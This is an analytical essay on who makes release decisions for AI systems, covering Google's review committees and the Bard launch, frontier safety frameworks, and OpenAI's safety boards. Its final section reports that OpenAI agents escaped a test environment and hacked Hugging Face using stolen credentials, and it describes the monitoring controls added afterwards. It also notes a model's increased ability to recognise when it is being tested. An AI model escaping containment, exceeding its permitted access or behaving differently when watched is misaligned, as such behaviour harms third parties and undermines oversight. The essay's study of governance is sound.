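# Who decides whether an AI system's benefits outweigh its risks: company review, outside audit and government approval

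## The judgement and the three ways of making it

A company that has finished a new AI system must decide whether to make it available, to whom, and under what conditions. This is the release decision. The company might sell access with filters in place, limit access to a few trusted customers, or publish the model's parameters so that anyone can download and keep them. Companies generally defend the decision with a benefit-risk judgement, meaning that they expect the good the system will do to outweigh the harm it could do. That harm could range from fraud to help with a biological weapon, and much of it would fall on people who never used the product.

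Google's *AI Principles* commit the company to developing and deploying AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". This wording was still in place on 24 September 2026, when ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, captured it for its entry *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks*.

Read literally, this is a fairly demanding test. A risk can be foreseeable without being likely, so Google has to count harms it thinks improbable, while only likely benefits go on the other side of the scale. And the benefits have to win by a wide margin. What the sentence lacks is a judge. Google does not specify who estimates the benefits, who decides that the margin is wide enough, or who could tell the company that it has got the answer wrong. (The 2018 version at least had a grammatical subject: Google would proceed "only where we believe that the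 benefits substantially outweigh the risks".)

In most cases, the company that will earn money from an AI system also decides whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The company usually knows the system better than anyone else, and its financial interest doesn't make its judgement wrong. But that interest is a reason to look closely at what the judgement consists of and which parts of it someone else could do.

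### The parts of a release decision

A decision to release an AI system has at least five parts, and different people can be responsible for them. Someone produces the evidence by testing the model and its safeguards. Someone uses that evidence to estimate the benefits and risks, which is a separate job because a test score is not a probability of disaster. Someone sets the standard for how much risk is tolerable for a given benefit. Someone accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place, and answers for it later. And someone has the power to stop the release.

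Buying a house involves a similar division of roles. A surveyor inspects the roof, the buyer guesses what repairs will cost, the bank sets the terms of the loan and can refuse it, and the buyer lives with any leaks. A bad enough survey may well end the purchase, but the surveyor does not decide whether to buy.

The three ways of reviewing a release differ in which of these parts they take out of the company's hands.

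*Internal review* is the examination of a planned release by people the company employs or appoints, such as an ethics committee, a safety team or a committee of the board. The decision stays within the company, with part of it moving from the people who want to ship the product to colleagues with a different job. This can matter a great deal if those colleagues can stop the release and the chief executive cannot simply overrule them, but much less if they only give advice.

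In an *external audit*, an outside body checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard and reports what it finds. The company is then no longer the only one checking the evidence, but it may still release a system that fails the audit unless a contract or law attaches some consequence to the finding. If the company wrote the standard, a clean report proves only that it followed its own rules, even when an outsider did the audit. Outside evaluators do similar work. They test the model itself or examine the company's evidence, usually by agreement with the company, but need not judge whether it met a standard.

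*Regulatory approval* is a public authority's permission, without which the company may not release the product. The authority sets the standard, decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, and can stop the release. Even under this arrangement, the strictest of the three, the company usually still produces the evidence, as drug makers do when they run their own trials. An authority that reads only the company's evidence has to trust whoever gathered it.

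Five questions are enough to tell one arrangement from another:

1. Who has the final word?
2. By what standard?
3. On whose evidence?
4. Who appoints and pays the reviewers?
5. What happens if they say no?

Who pays the reviewer matters because a reviewer who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and because the company that commissions a review often keeps editorial control over what the reviewer publishes. A reviewer's "no" can stop a release, delay it, lead to a fine for the company, or produce a critical paragraph in a document that few people read. The effect can differ even between reviewers with the same title.

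### A worked example

Even if the company weighs the benefits and risks honestly and competently, it still matters that the company is the one doing it. An invented example with round numbers shows why.

A release would earn the company $2bn in profit and give users $3bn of value beyond what they pay. It also has a 1% chance of leading to $400bn of harm. The company would bear $10bn of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the rest. The company's expected gain is $2bn minus 1% of $10bn, which is $1.9bn. Society's expected gain, including the company's, is $5bn minus 1% of $400bn, which is $1bn. Both are positive, so there is no conflict and the release should go ahead.

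Now let the chance of harm be 2%. The company still expects to gain $1.8bn. Society expects to lose $3bn.

| Chance of the harm | Company's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1.95bn | $3bn |
| 1% | $1.9bn | $1bn |
| 1.25% | $1.875bn | $0 |
| 2% | $1.8bn | −$3bn |
| 20% | $0 | −$75bn |

A company acting in its own interest does not count harm to outsiders. Of the $400bn, $390bn falls on other people, so doubling the probability costs the company $0.1bn and society $4bn. A release breaks even for society when the chance of harm is 1.25%, and for the company when it is 20%. Between those two figures, a company that follows its own interest will release the system and leave society as a whole worse off, even if no one has lied or miscalculated. Managers may care about strangers, and heavier liability would narrow the gap, but liability can easily be set too high.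 If the company had to pay for the entire $400bn, it would hold back at any chance above 0.5%, because it collects only $2bn of the $5bn benefit. It would then refuse some releases that would do more good than harm. A public reviewer who takes the blame for harm and gets no credit for benefits is also biased towards refusing.

The verdict also depends on a probability that nobody knows. A 1% chance of harm would make the release good and a 2% chance would make it bad, but the event has never happened, so there is no track record to show which figure is right. If careful people put the chance anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, society's expected result ranges from a gain of $3bn to a loss of $3bn. Whoever chooses the estimate within that range therefore decides the verdict, and an outsider would struggle to show that the estimate was wrong.

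The word "substantially" also needs a numerical definition or, failing that, a rule on who bears the burden of proof. At a 1% chance of harm, society gets $5bn of benefit against $4bn of expected harm, a ratio of 1.25 to 1. If "substantially" means two to one, the chance of harm must not exceed 0.625%, and if it means ten to one, the limit is 0.125%. In the company's private accounts, the ratio at a 1% chance is 20 to 1, which anybody would call substantial. With a break-even limit of 1.25% and the same range of estimates, the release waits if the company must prove that the chance is below the limit, but goes ahead if an objector must prove that it is above.

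Comparing expected values is a crude way to weigh benefits against risks because an irreversible catastrophe counts as just another large number. Many people would therefore want the benefits to exceed the risks by a wider margin, but somebody still has to decide how wide it should be.

### What the companies have put in writing

One would expect a company's safety framework to identify who makes the judgement. This is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, which safeguards they require and who decides. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that specialises in testing AI models. Such policies are typically based on capability thresholds, levels of ability in areas such as biological weapons or hacking at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

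*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, is the closest reading of these documents. The team drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored all twelve frameworks on each criterion from 0 to 100%. One researcher did the initial scoring of how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, another did the same for how they govern them, and two more checked the scores for consistency. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

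Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk governance, the part that concerns who decides and who checks, the median was 20%. The details are more telling than the totals:

- The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a post in any detail.
- Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.
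- Only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25% on having a board committee that oversees risk.
- External audit did somewhat better. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising annual audits, and Anthropic 75%, though Anthropic limited its reviews to whether it had followed its procedures, leaving aside whether the results were safe.
- All twelve scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

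A company that copied the best clause on each governance criterion from its competitors would have scored 75%. Most of the missing provisions therefore don't require new research, because another company in the industry has already written them.

Stelling and colleagues report that it is "not clear who has final decision or veto rights", yet rules for go/no-go decisions were the strongest element of decision-making in the frameworks, with ten companies scoring 50% or above. This is probably partly because a company earns points for describing a procedure, and a clear procedure may still not settle what happens when someone senior wants to depart from it. OpenAI scored 90% for its safety advisory committee, although its leadership may decide without that committee. For some companies, "not clear" is too strong. OpenAI reserves final decisions to its leadership, and Anthropic gave them to its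 chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, so in both cases the company decides. The description does fit Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. An earlier version of its framework named three internal councils, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

The scores measure documents, so a company with sound habits but terse paperwork would do badly. A promise also earns points whether or not the process behind it is any good. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. These limitations don't change the finding most relevant to the worked example, which is that no company published probability and severity figures for its risk scenarios. Without those figures, an outsider can't check the calculation.

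Some of the documents have also changed since the team scored them. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version the team had assessed, dropping its promise to pause unilaterally and explaining at length why. Meta replaced its framework on 8 April 2026, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

In its old framework, Meta tried to do openly what Google's sentence only implies. Meta (2025) undertook to consider both risks and benefits for any model below its "critical" threshold, the level at which a model would make possible a catastrophic scenario that could not otherwise occur. It devoted a section to assessing benefits, where it acknowledged that benefits and harms arrive on different timescales, that the value of research is hard to put in dollars, and that even a dollar figure leaves open how much the gain matters to society. In the accompanying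 announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, the company called the potential benefits its main reason for building the technology. But Meta also barred the release of models at its "high" threshold until safeguards reduced the risk, so benefits could decide a public release only where it already rated the catastrophic risk as moderate. The decision fell to "a leadership team", which the framework did not describe further.

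The 2026 version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is better on that last point. It lets the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. But the director works under the Chief AI Officer, and a later passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment, so the director probably could not approve a release alone. The same two people assign the model's risk rating beforehand. The standard is also more concrete. In one illustration, Meta would require a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test about biological weapons, and 40% of the time under a typical set of attempts to break the safeguards. An outsider could check figures like these, but Meta still decides whether 40% is enough.

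Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Thresholds, which are sets of abilities that could significantly harm the public if someone misused them. When a model crosses one, Stelling and colleagues note, the testing team reports to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president in charge of the organisation that developed the model. Senior leaders then decide whether to go ahead.

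These are different tests, and each has a drawback. A threshold on dangerous capability is easier for an outsider to check, because no promised benefit can excuse crossing it, but it could hold back a system that would do far more good than harm. Meta's weighing of benefits against risks avoids that mistake, but when benefits are hard to measure, an assessor who wants to release the system can use them to justify almost anything. Both companies make all five parts of the decision internally.

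The most recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts decided for themselves how to weight the evidence. The section on safety frameworks has the same four headings as the SaferAI study, so agreement between the index and that study is weaker confirmation than it might look.

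The Future of Life Institute credited five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) with publishing or updating fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. But it found that these frameworks still sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority, and that all five companies except xAI had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if they came near a danger threshold. It found no procedure at xAI that linked a crossed threshold to a release decision, and it urged OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the safety advisory committee. It could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

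## Google: review committees and the launch of Bard

Google has had some version of its benefit-risk test since June 2018, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's first AI principles. He did so under pressure from employees, who had been protesting against Project Maven, Google's contract to develop AI to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense.

The test appeared twice in Google's earlier text. Under the objective "be socially beneficial", the company promised to proceed where it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. It repeated the test in almost the same words in a list of applications it would not pursue. There Google ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, and promised that where it saw a "material risk of harm" it would proceed only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and would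 add safety constraints. Without any such weighing, it also ruled out weapons, surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights.

In February 2025 Google rewrote the principles and dropped the list. It kept the balancing test, which now comes first under the heading "Bold innovation", while testing, oversight and safeguards come under "Responsible development and deployment". Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published the same month, described the test as "core" to the principles.

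Losing the list matters more than the new headings, because an employee or a journalist can judge, at least roughly, whether a product is a weapon without seeing Google's estimates. The old wording left some room, since it covered only technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. Under the current text, Google can weigh a weapons contract like any other project, subject to a general commitment to align its work with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The rewrite also removed the closest thing to a method in the document, four factors Google had promised to use in evaluating likely uses: how close a technology was to a harmful use, whether others already offered something similar, how large its impact would be, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or building a custom one.

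Critics had asked for a clearer method from the start. In *Google's new principles on AI need to be better* (2018), the human-rights researchers McGregor and Ng pointed out that Google promised "appropriate human direction and control" without explaining who decides what is appropriate, or on what basis. They wanted independent oversight, human-rights impact assessments and a way for people who are harmed to bring a claim. They also rejected weighing benefits against risks, arguing that a company may not benefit some people at the expense of the rights of others.

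This last objection is probably too strong. Courts balance some rights, such as privacy and free expression, against other interests. But a government that restricts those rights has to justify the restriction to a court, while Google, under its principles, has to persuade only itself. So even if balancing is legitimate, the narrower complaint about who decides still holds.

### How a review works

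Google's undated one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, describes four steps: intake, analysis, decision and adjustment.

At intake, any team can ask for advice, and the reviewers also consider new research papers, product ideas and other projects. They identify the principles that apply. During analysis, they assess the scale and scope of the potential benefits and harms, consult colleagues who specialise in fields such as privacy, security and fairness, and apply precedents from earlier reviews. They then decide whether Google should pursue the application. If the decision might affect several products, a council of senior executives makes it instead, and the outcome can become a precedent. During adjustment, the reviewers recommend technical tests and ways to reduce the harm, and consult trusted outside advisers if necessary.

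Borrowing precedent from the law is sensible because it gives reviewers earlier decisions to cite when a manager wants a different answer. But courts publish their judgments, whereas outsiders learn of Google's precedents only when Google chooses to describe them, so they can't easily tell whether a new decision is consistent with the old ones.

Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes the people involved in more detail. Product teams had their own specialists in privacy, user experience, and trust and safety. Dedicated review bodies sat above them, including a Health Ethics Committee, committees for particular parts of the business, and a central Responsible Innovation team, which Google had founded in 2018 with about half a dozen full-time staff. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives, was at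 the top. It took the cases that other bodies escalated, along with the most complex and precedent-setting ones, and made policy that applied to several product areas.

This arrangement gave the hardest decisions to people with the authority to enforce a refusal. Those people also ran businesses that could earn revenue from some of the projects they reviewed.

Google's review committees did refuse some products. In 2018 the cloud division's product reviewers proposed not to sell a general-purpose facial recognition interface, which would have let customers build face matching into their own software, until Google had worked through the technical and policy questions. The council agreed. Google Cloud later developed a much narrower service for recognising celebrities, and had to get the council's approval before releasing it.

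Google Cloud also had a deal committee for custom AI work for individual customers. Its four members, all senior executives, had to agree on every decision. This gave each member a veto over contracts, although the committee could escalate cases, so one member's objection might only have sent a contract to more senior people. A unanimity rule is still much harder to get around than a majority vote or a duty to consult.

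The committees' longest-running case concerned creditworthiness. Google had noted since 2017 that algorithms for judging credit risk could be unfair. In 2019 the cloud product committee decided that a credit product built with the technology and data then available could disadvantage people by gender or race, and it confirmed the decision in mid-2020. Meanwhile, the deal committee rejected many proposals for custom credit systems. Google Cloud then paused all such custom work until it could reduce the risks appropriately, and the pause was still in force when Google published its 2021 update.

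The following year, Google reached a similar decision about Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes the case. Reviewers worried about deepfakes and stereotypes, and Google at first blocked the model from depicting people even in internal tests. Testers complained, partly because competitors' models had no such block. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces to check whether existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones. It worked well, and they narrowed the ban to photorealistic faces. Preliminary tests also showed that Imagen tended to depict people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes, and Google decided not to release it to the public without further safeguards.

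Google chose these examples itself, and outsiders cannot tell how much business it lost through the refusals. Still, the examples are evidence that internal review could stop a product, in Imagen's case even when competitors already offered something similar.

Everyone with a vote in this structure worked for Google. The company once tried to bring in outsiders. On 26 March 2019 it announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year. More than two thousand employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another appointee declined his seat. On 4 April, before the council had met, Google told the news site Vox that it was ending the council.

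The council could only have given advice, so its collapse did not remove a check on releases. But the collapse shows a difficulty with outside boards that a company appoints by itself. Because Google had chosen every member, employees treated each appointment as a statement of the company's values, and the dispute over membership ended the council before it could review anything.

### Bard

In 2021 the Advanced Technology Review Council considered large language models, the systems that generate text and underlie today's chatbots. Google reported that year that the council had decided research could continue "cautiously" but that the company should not launch any such model without a full AI Principles review. In Google's published account, the council did not specify what the review would have to conclude for a launch to go ahead.

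OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By December, Google's leaders had declared a "code red", according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which drew on 18 current and former employees and on internal documents. That month Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, told the group that it might have to compromise to release products faster. Google scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release. Child safety would still require 100%, but she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

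Google lowered its fairness standard because a competitor had released a product. A company can reasonably decide that 99% fairness is an unrealistic target for a chatbot, but nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that Google had learned that bias was less harmful than it had thought. Google had set the standard itself, so it could relax it in a private meeting without anyone else's approval.

Google developed Bard as its answer to ChatGPT, and employees who tried it before launch were alarmed. One reported that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would have led to a crash. Another said it gave answers about scuba diving that would probably have caused serious injury or death. In February 2023, an employee posted a plea in an internal message group for Google not to launch Bard. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the post, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory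 or badly wrong.

Accounts differ on what happened in March. According to a New York Times report summarised in Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023), two reviewers on Gennai's team wrote a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release, because they thought the chatbot was not ready despite its safeguards. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation.

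Gennai said she added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and passed the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business. She told Bloomberg that these leaders decided a "limited experimental launch" was appropriate, with continued training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She also told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed.

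The accounts conflict on whether Gennai's changes made the risks look larger or smaller, and only a comparison of the two versions of the document could settle that. They may not conflict on the missing recommendation. If Gennai believed that reviewers should not make one, that would explain why she removed it. Her view of their role is hard to reconcile with Google's summary of the process, in which the reviewers "decide whether to pursue or not pursue" an application. But Google also says in that summary that a council of executives handles decisions that might affect several products, and the decision on Bard could well have been one of those. Neither news report names the Advanced Technology Review Council, though the group that Gennai described sounds very much like it.

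On either version, executives with responsibility for Google's products and business made the release decision. They also accepted the residual risk. What remains uncertain is how much they knew. A longer list of risks is a poor substitute for a recommendation, because any novel product has a long list and the executives would have to guess how worried the reviewers were. If Gennai removed the sentence and nobody mentioned it, they approved Bard without learning that the two people assigned to examine it wanted to stop it. (They may have heard by other routes. The message that nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed was hardly a secret.)

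Launching Bard may still have been the right decision. Some employees told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. People could already get confident nonsense from ChatGPT, and Google could change or withdraw Bard after launch. A competent outside reviewer might well have approved the same limited release, but would have had to see the recommendation against it and explain why they disagreed.

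The wider review process was also weaker than Google's description suggested. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were "almost entirely voluntary", except for research papers and Google Cloud's products and customer deals. They said research in sensitive areas, such as biometrics or children, also had to be reviewed. Staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products said they had been told not to obstruct or try to kill generative AI tools. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its principles.

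Within about a year, Google held back Imagen over stereotypes and released Bard despite its own reviewers' reported objections. One difference is that by the time of Bard, Google's leaders thought they could lose the search business if they waited. Internal reviewers most need the power to stop a release when a company is under this kind of pressure, but by Gennai's account, her reviewers were not even supposed to recommend stopping Bard's.

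### Who decides now

Google describes its launch process briefly in its 2025 progress report. The company says "executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI" examine test results, safeguards and risks before deciding whether to launch. The same reviewers oversee the policies they apply.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out a separate procedure for the most serious risks. Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or undermine human control. For each risk, Google defines one or more Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards might create a heightened risk of severe harm. In this version, Google also added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm, though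 so far only for weapons and loss of human control.

Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google tests how close the model comes to these thresholds. If it reaches none of them, Google considers the risk acceptable. If it reaches one, Google develops safeguards and assesses the residual risk. At a critical level, Google also writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. The release must then wait until "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable.

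That phrase comes from version 3.0, and version 3.1 does little to explain it. Google DeepMind added a one-paragraph section on governance that describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated" without specifying who holds them. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, welcomed the lower thresholds but complained that readers still can't tell who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree, the two things one would most want to know after Bard.

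The standard is also looser than it first appears. Google has to judge that the risk is "acceptable", and it may consider what other companies have released. If a competitor's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This is sound reasoning for a single release, since a criminal would use the less protected model anyway. But if every company reasons this way, the most careless one sets the standard for the rest. Similarly, Google recommends a level of security against theft for each critical threshold, but may settle for less if it judges that the benefits of publishing the model's parameters outweigh the risks. The benefits don't have to outweigh the risks "substantially" in this case, although nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public.

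Google involves outside experts "as needed", so in practice it decides when to consult them. Outside review can be useful. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, examined one of Google DeepMind's published safety cases and raised new, substantive concerns. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with the authorities, but the framework gives them no say in the release.

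On 30 September 2026, Google announced its latest flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, but gave access only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts so that hackers could not misuse it, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google voluntarily gave the US government early access and planned to gather feedback from testers before a wider release. Under its Fairwind programme, Google vetted whole organisations, limited access to approved teams and prohibited them from sharing or reselling it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. At that point Google had given no date for a public release.

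The restriction lasted less than two weeks. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. By comparison, Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed that AI companies submit new models for outside review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and perhaps later as a requirement.

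Outsiders have far more evidence about Argon than they had about Bard. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the AI commentator thezvi praised the report's 217-page length but often could not tell what its scores meant. He also accused Google of switching between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. He read the report as showing that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached some of the framework's thresholds. He also read it as showing that Argon was much more likely than its predecessors to recognise that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. In the shorter model card, Google reported that the results of its attempts to provoke harmful behaviour "satisfied required launch thresholds",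 which Google had also set.

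## OpenAI: safety boards with the power to stop a release

Google's reviewers could examine Bard, but executives decided whether to launch it. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with more power in 2021. Microsoft said in 2023 that neither company could deploy a model above a certain level of capability without the board's approval. The review was still internal, because the board belonged to the two companies, but each had a say over the other's releases.

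In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had reportedly run the test without going to the safety board first, and that the board did nothing to prevent a wider launch once it found out. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved any OpenAI model. It then corrected itself, saying that small trials had included some results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand but had approved them later.

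A small trial of a search engine probably put few people in danger, and the board may have been right to approve it. But the approval came too late to prevent the trial. Microsoft had the model and its own servers, so the safeguard depended on Microsoft's willingness to ask for approval first.

OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the test by accident. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting. Hagey also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told the directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but that when Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

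Court testimony in 2026 included a similar account from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She gave a video deposition in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk accuses OpenAI of illegally betraying its non-profit founding. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), Murati testified that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". Hagey had earlier reported what looks like the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo and the joint board with Microsoft.

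Murati spoke under oath and was in a position to know, although she now runs a competing company. Her testimony concerns what Altman told a senior manager, not what he told the board. Toner is the main witness on the latter. She said in 2024 that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, replied that an outside review had found that concerns about product safety or security did not cause Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. This may well be true, but it does not address whether Altman misinformed the directors, who can overrule only the decisions they hear about.

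### The present chain of decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's current procedure and covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. Its concern is "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each risk has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented kind of danger, and needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

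Before a deployment, staff test the model and send a report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it considers a second report on how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. It can then recommend deployment, ask for further tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI wants the group to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

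The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. Management appoints the group's members to one-year terms. It also appoints the chair, who settles disagreements within the group. Management can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

OpenAI's arrangement makes one identifiable person answerable for the decision, which Google DeepMind's does not. It also has an advantage over giving a committee a veto, which the committee might use to avoid blame. Its weakness is that management picks the advisers, receives their advice and may ignore it.

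OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Unlike Google in its AI principles, it does not weigh benefits against risks, so a model is not allowed to be more dangerous because it is very useful. But "sufficiently" is about as vague as "substantially", and OpenAI does not define it as a probability. The company may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. It sets stricter conditions for this than Google DeepMind does: it must announce the change, find that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

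Most of the evidence comes from inside OpenAI. The company brings in outside testers if it thinks a deployment warrants them, and the advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for a major deployment, but not the recommendation. If management overruled the group, employees may therefore be able to find out, but outsiders would have to rely on a leak.

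### The committee above the chief executive

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a board committee that oversees management. According to the framework, it can review decisions and demand reports, but the power to reverse a decision belongs to the full board.

OpenAI went further in 2025, when it restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. One was that the committee, which belongs to the Foundation, could order safeguards, including a halt to a release, even where OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. Another was that directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide matters of safety and security. Google's published process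 includes no similar power to stop a release.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. In September 2024, OpenAI made it independent of management, and Altman left it. The other members at that time were Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. The committee's members are more independent than those of the Safety Advisory Group, who work for the person they advise, but they are not outsiders to the business.

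Only two of the Foundation's eleven directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, do not also sit on the for-profit company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics. The Foundation appointed Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before California's deadline for a second director who was not on both boards. The critics call this the bare minimum and suspect it was a public relations move after the summer's events. Their complaint about the overlap is fair, because a director who promises to think only of the mission when safety comes up still has to think about investors for the rest of the meeting, and nobody outside can tell which consideration determined a decision.

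It is also hard to tell whether the committee has ever used its power. Kolter declined to answer in a November 2025 interview, saying the committee's proceedings were confidential.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). About 700 agents took part over some two and a half days, in the account California later gave a court. (METR, the nonprofit, investigated on site.)

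The model responsible had not been released, so the procedures for deciding whether to release a system did not apply when the harm occurred. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards it was using for customers at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the experiments that led to the attack on Hugging Face had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

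*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, explains part of the gap. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training and test run in which models could use tools. After the attack, it stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then let them resume one by one under tighter controls. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

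When OpenAI's new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Unresolved doubt is enough reason to pause, and the teams don't have to persuade the chief executive first. No such default applies when the Safety Advisory Group doubts a release. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

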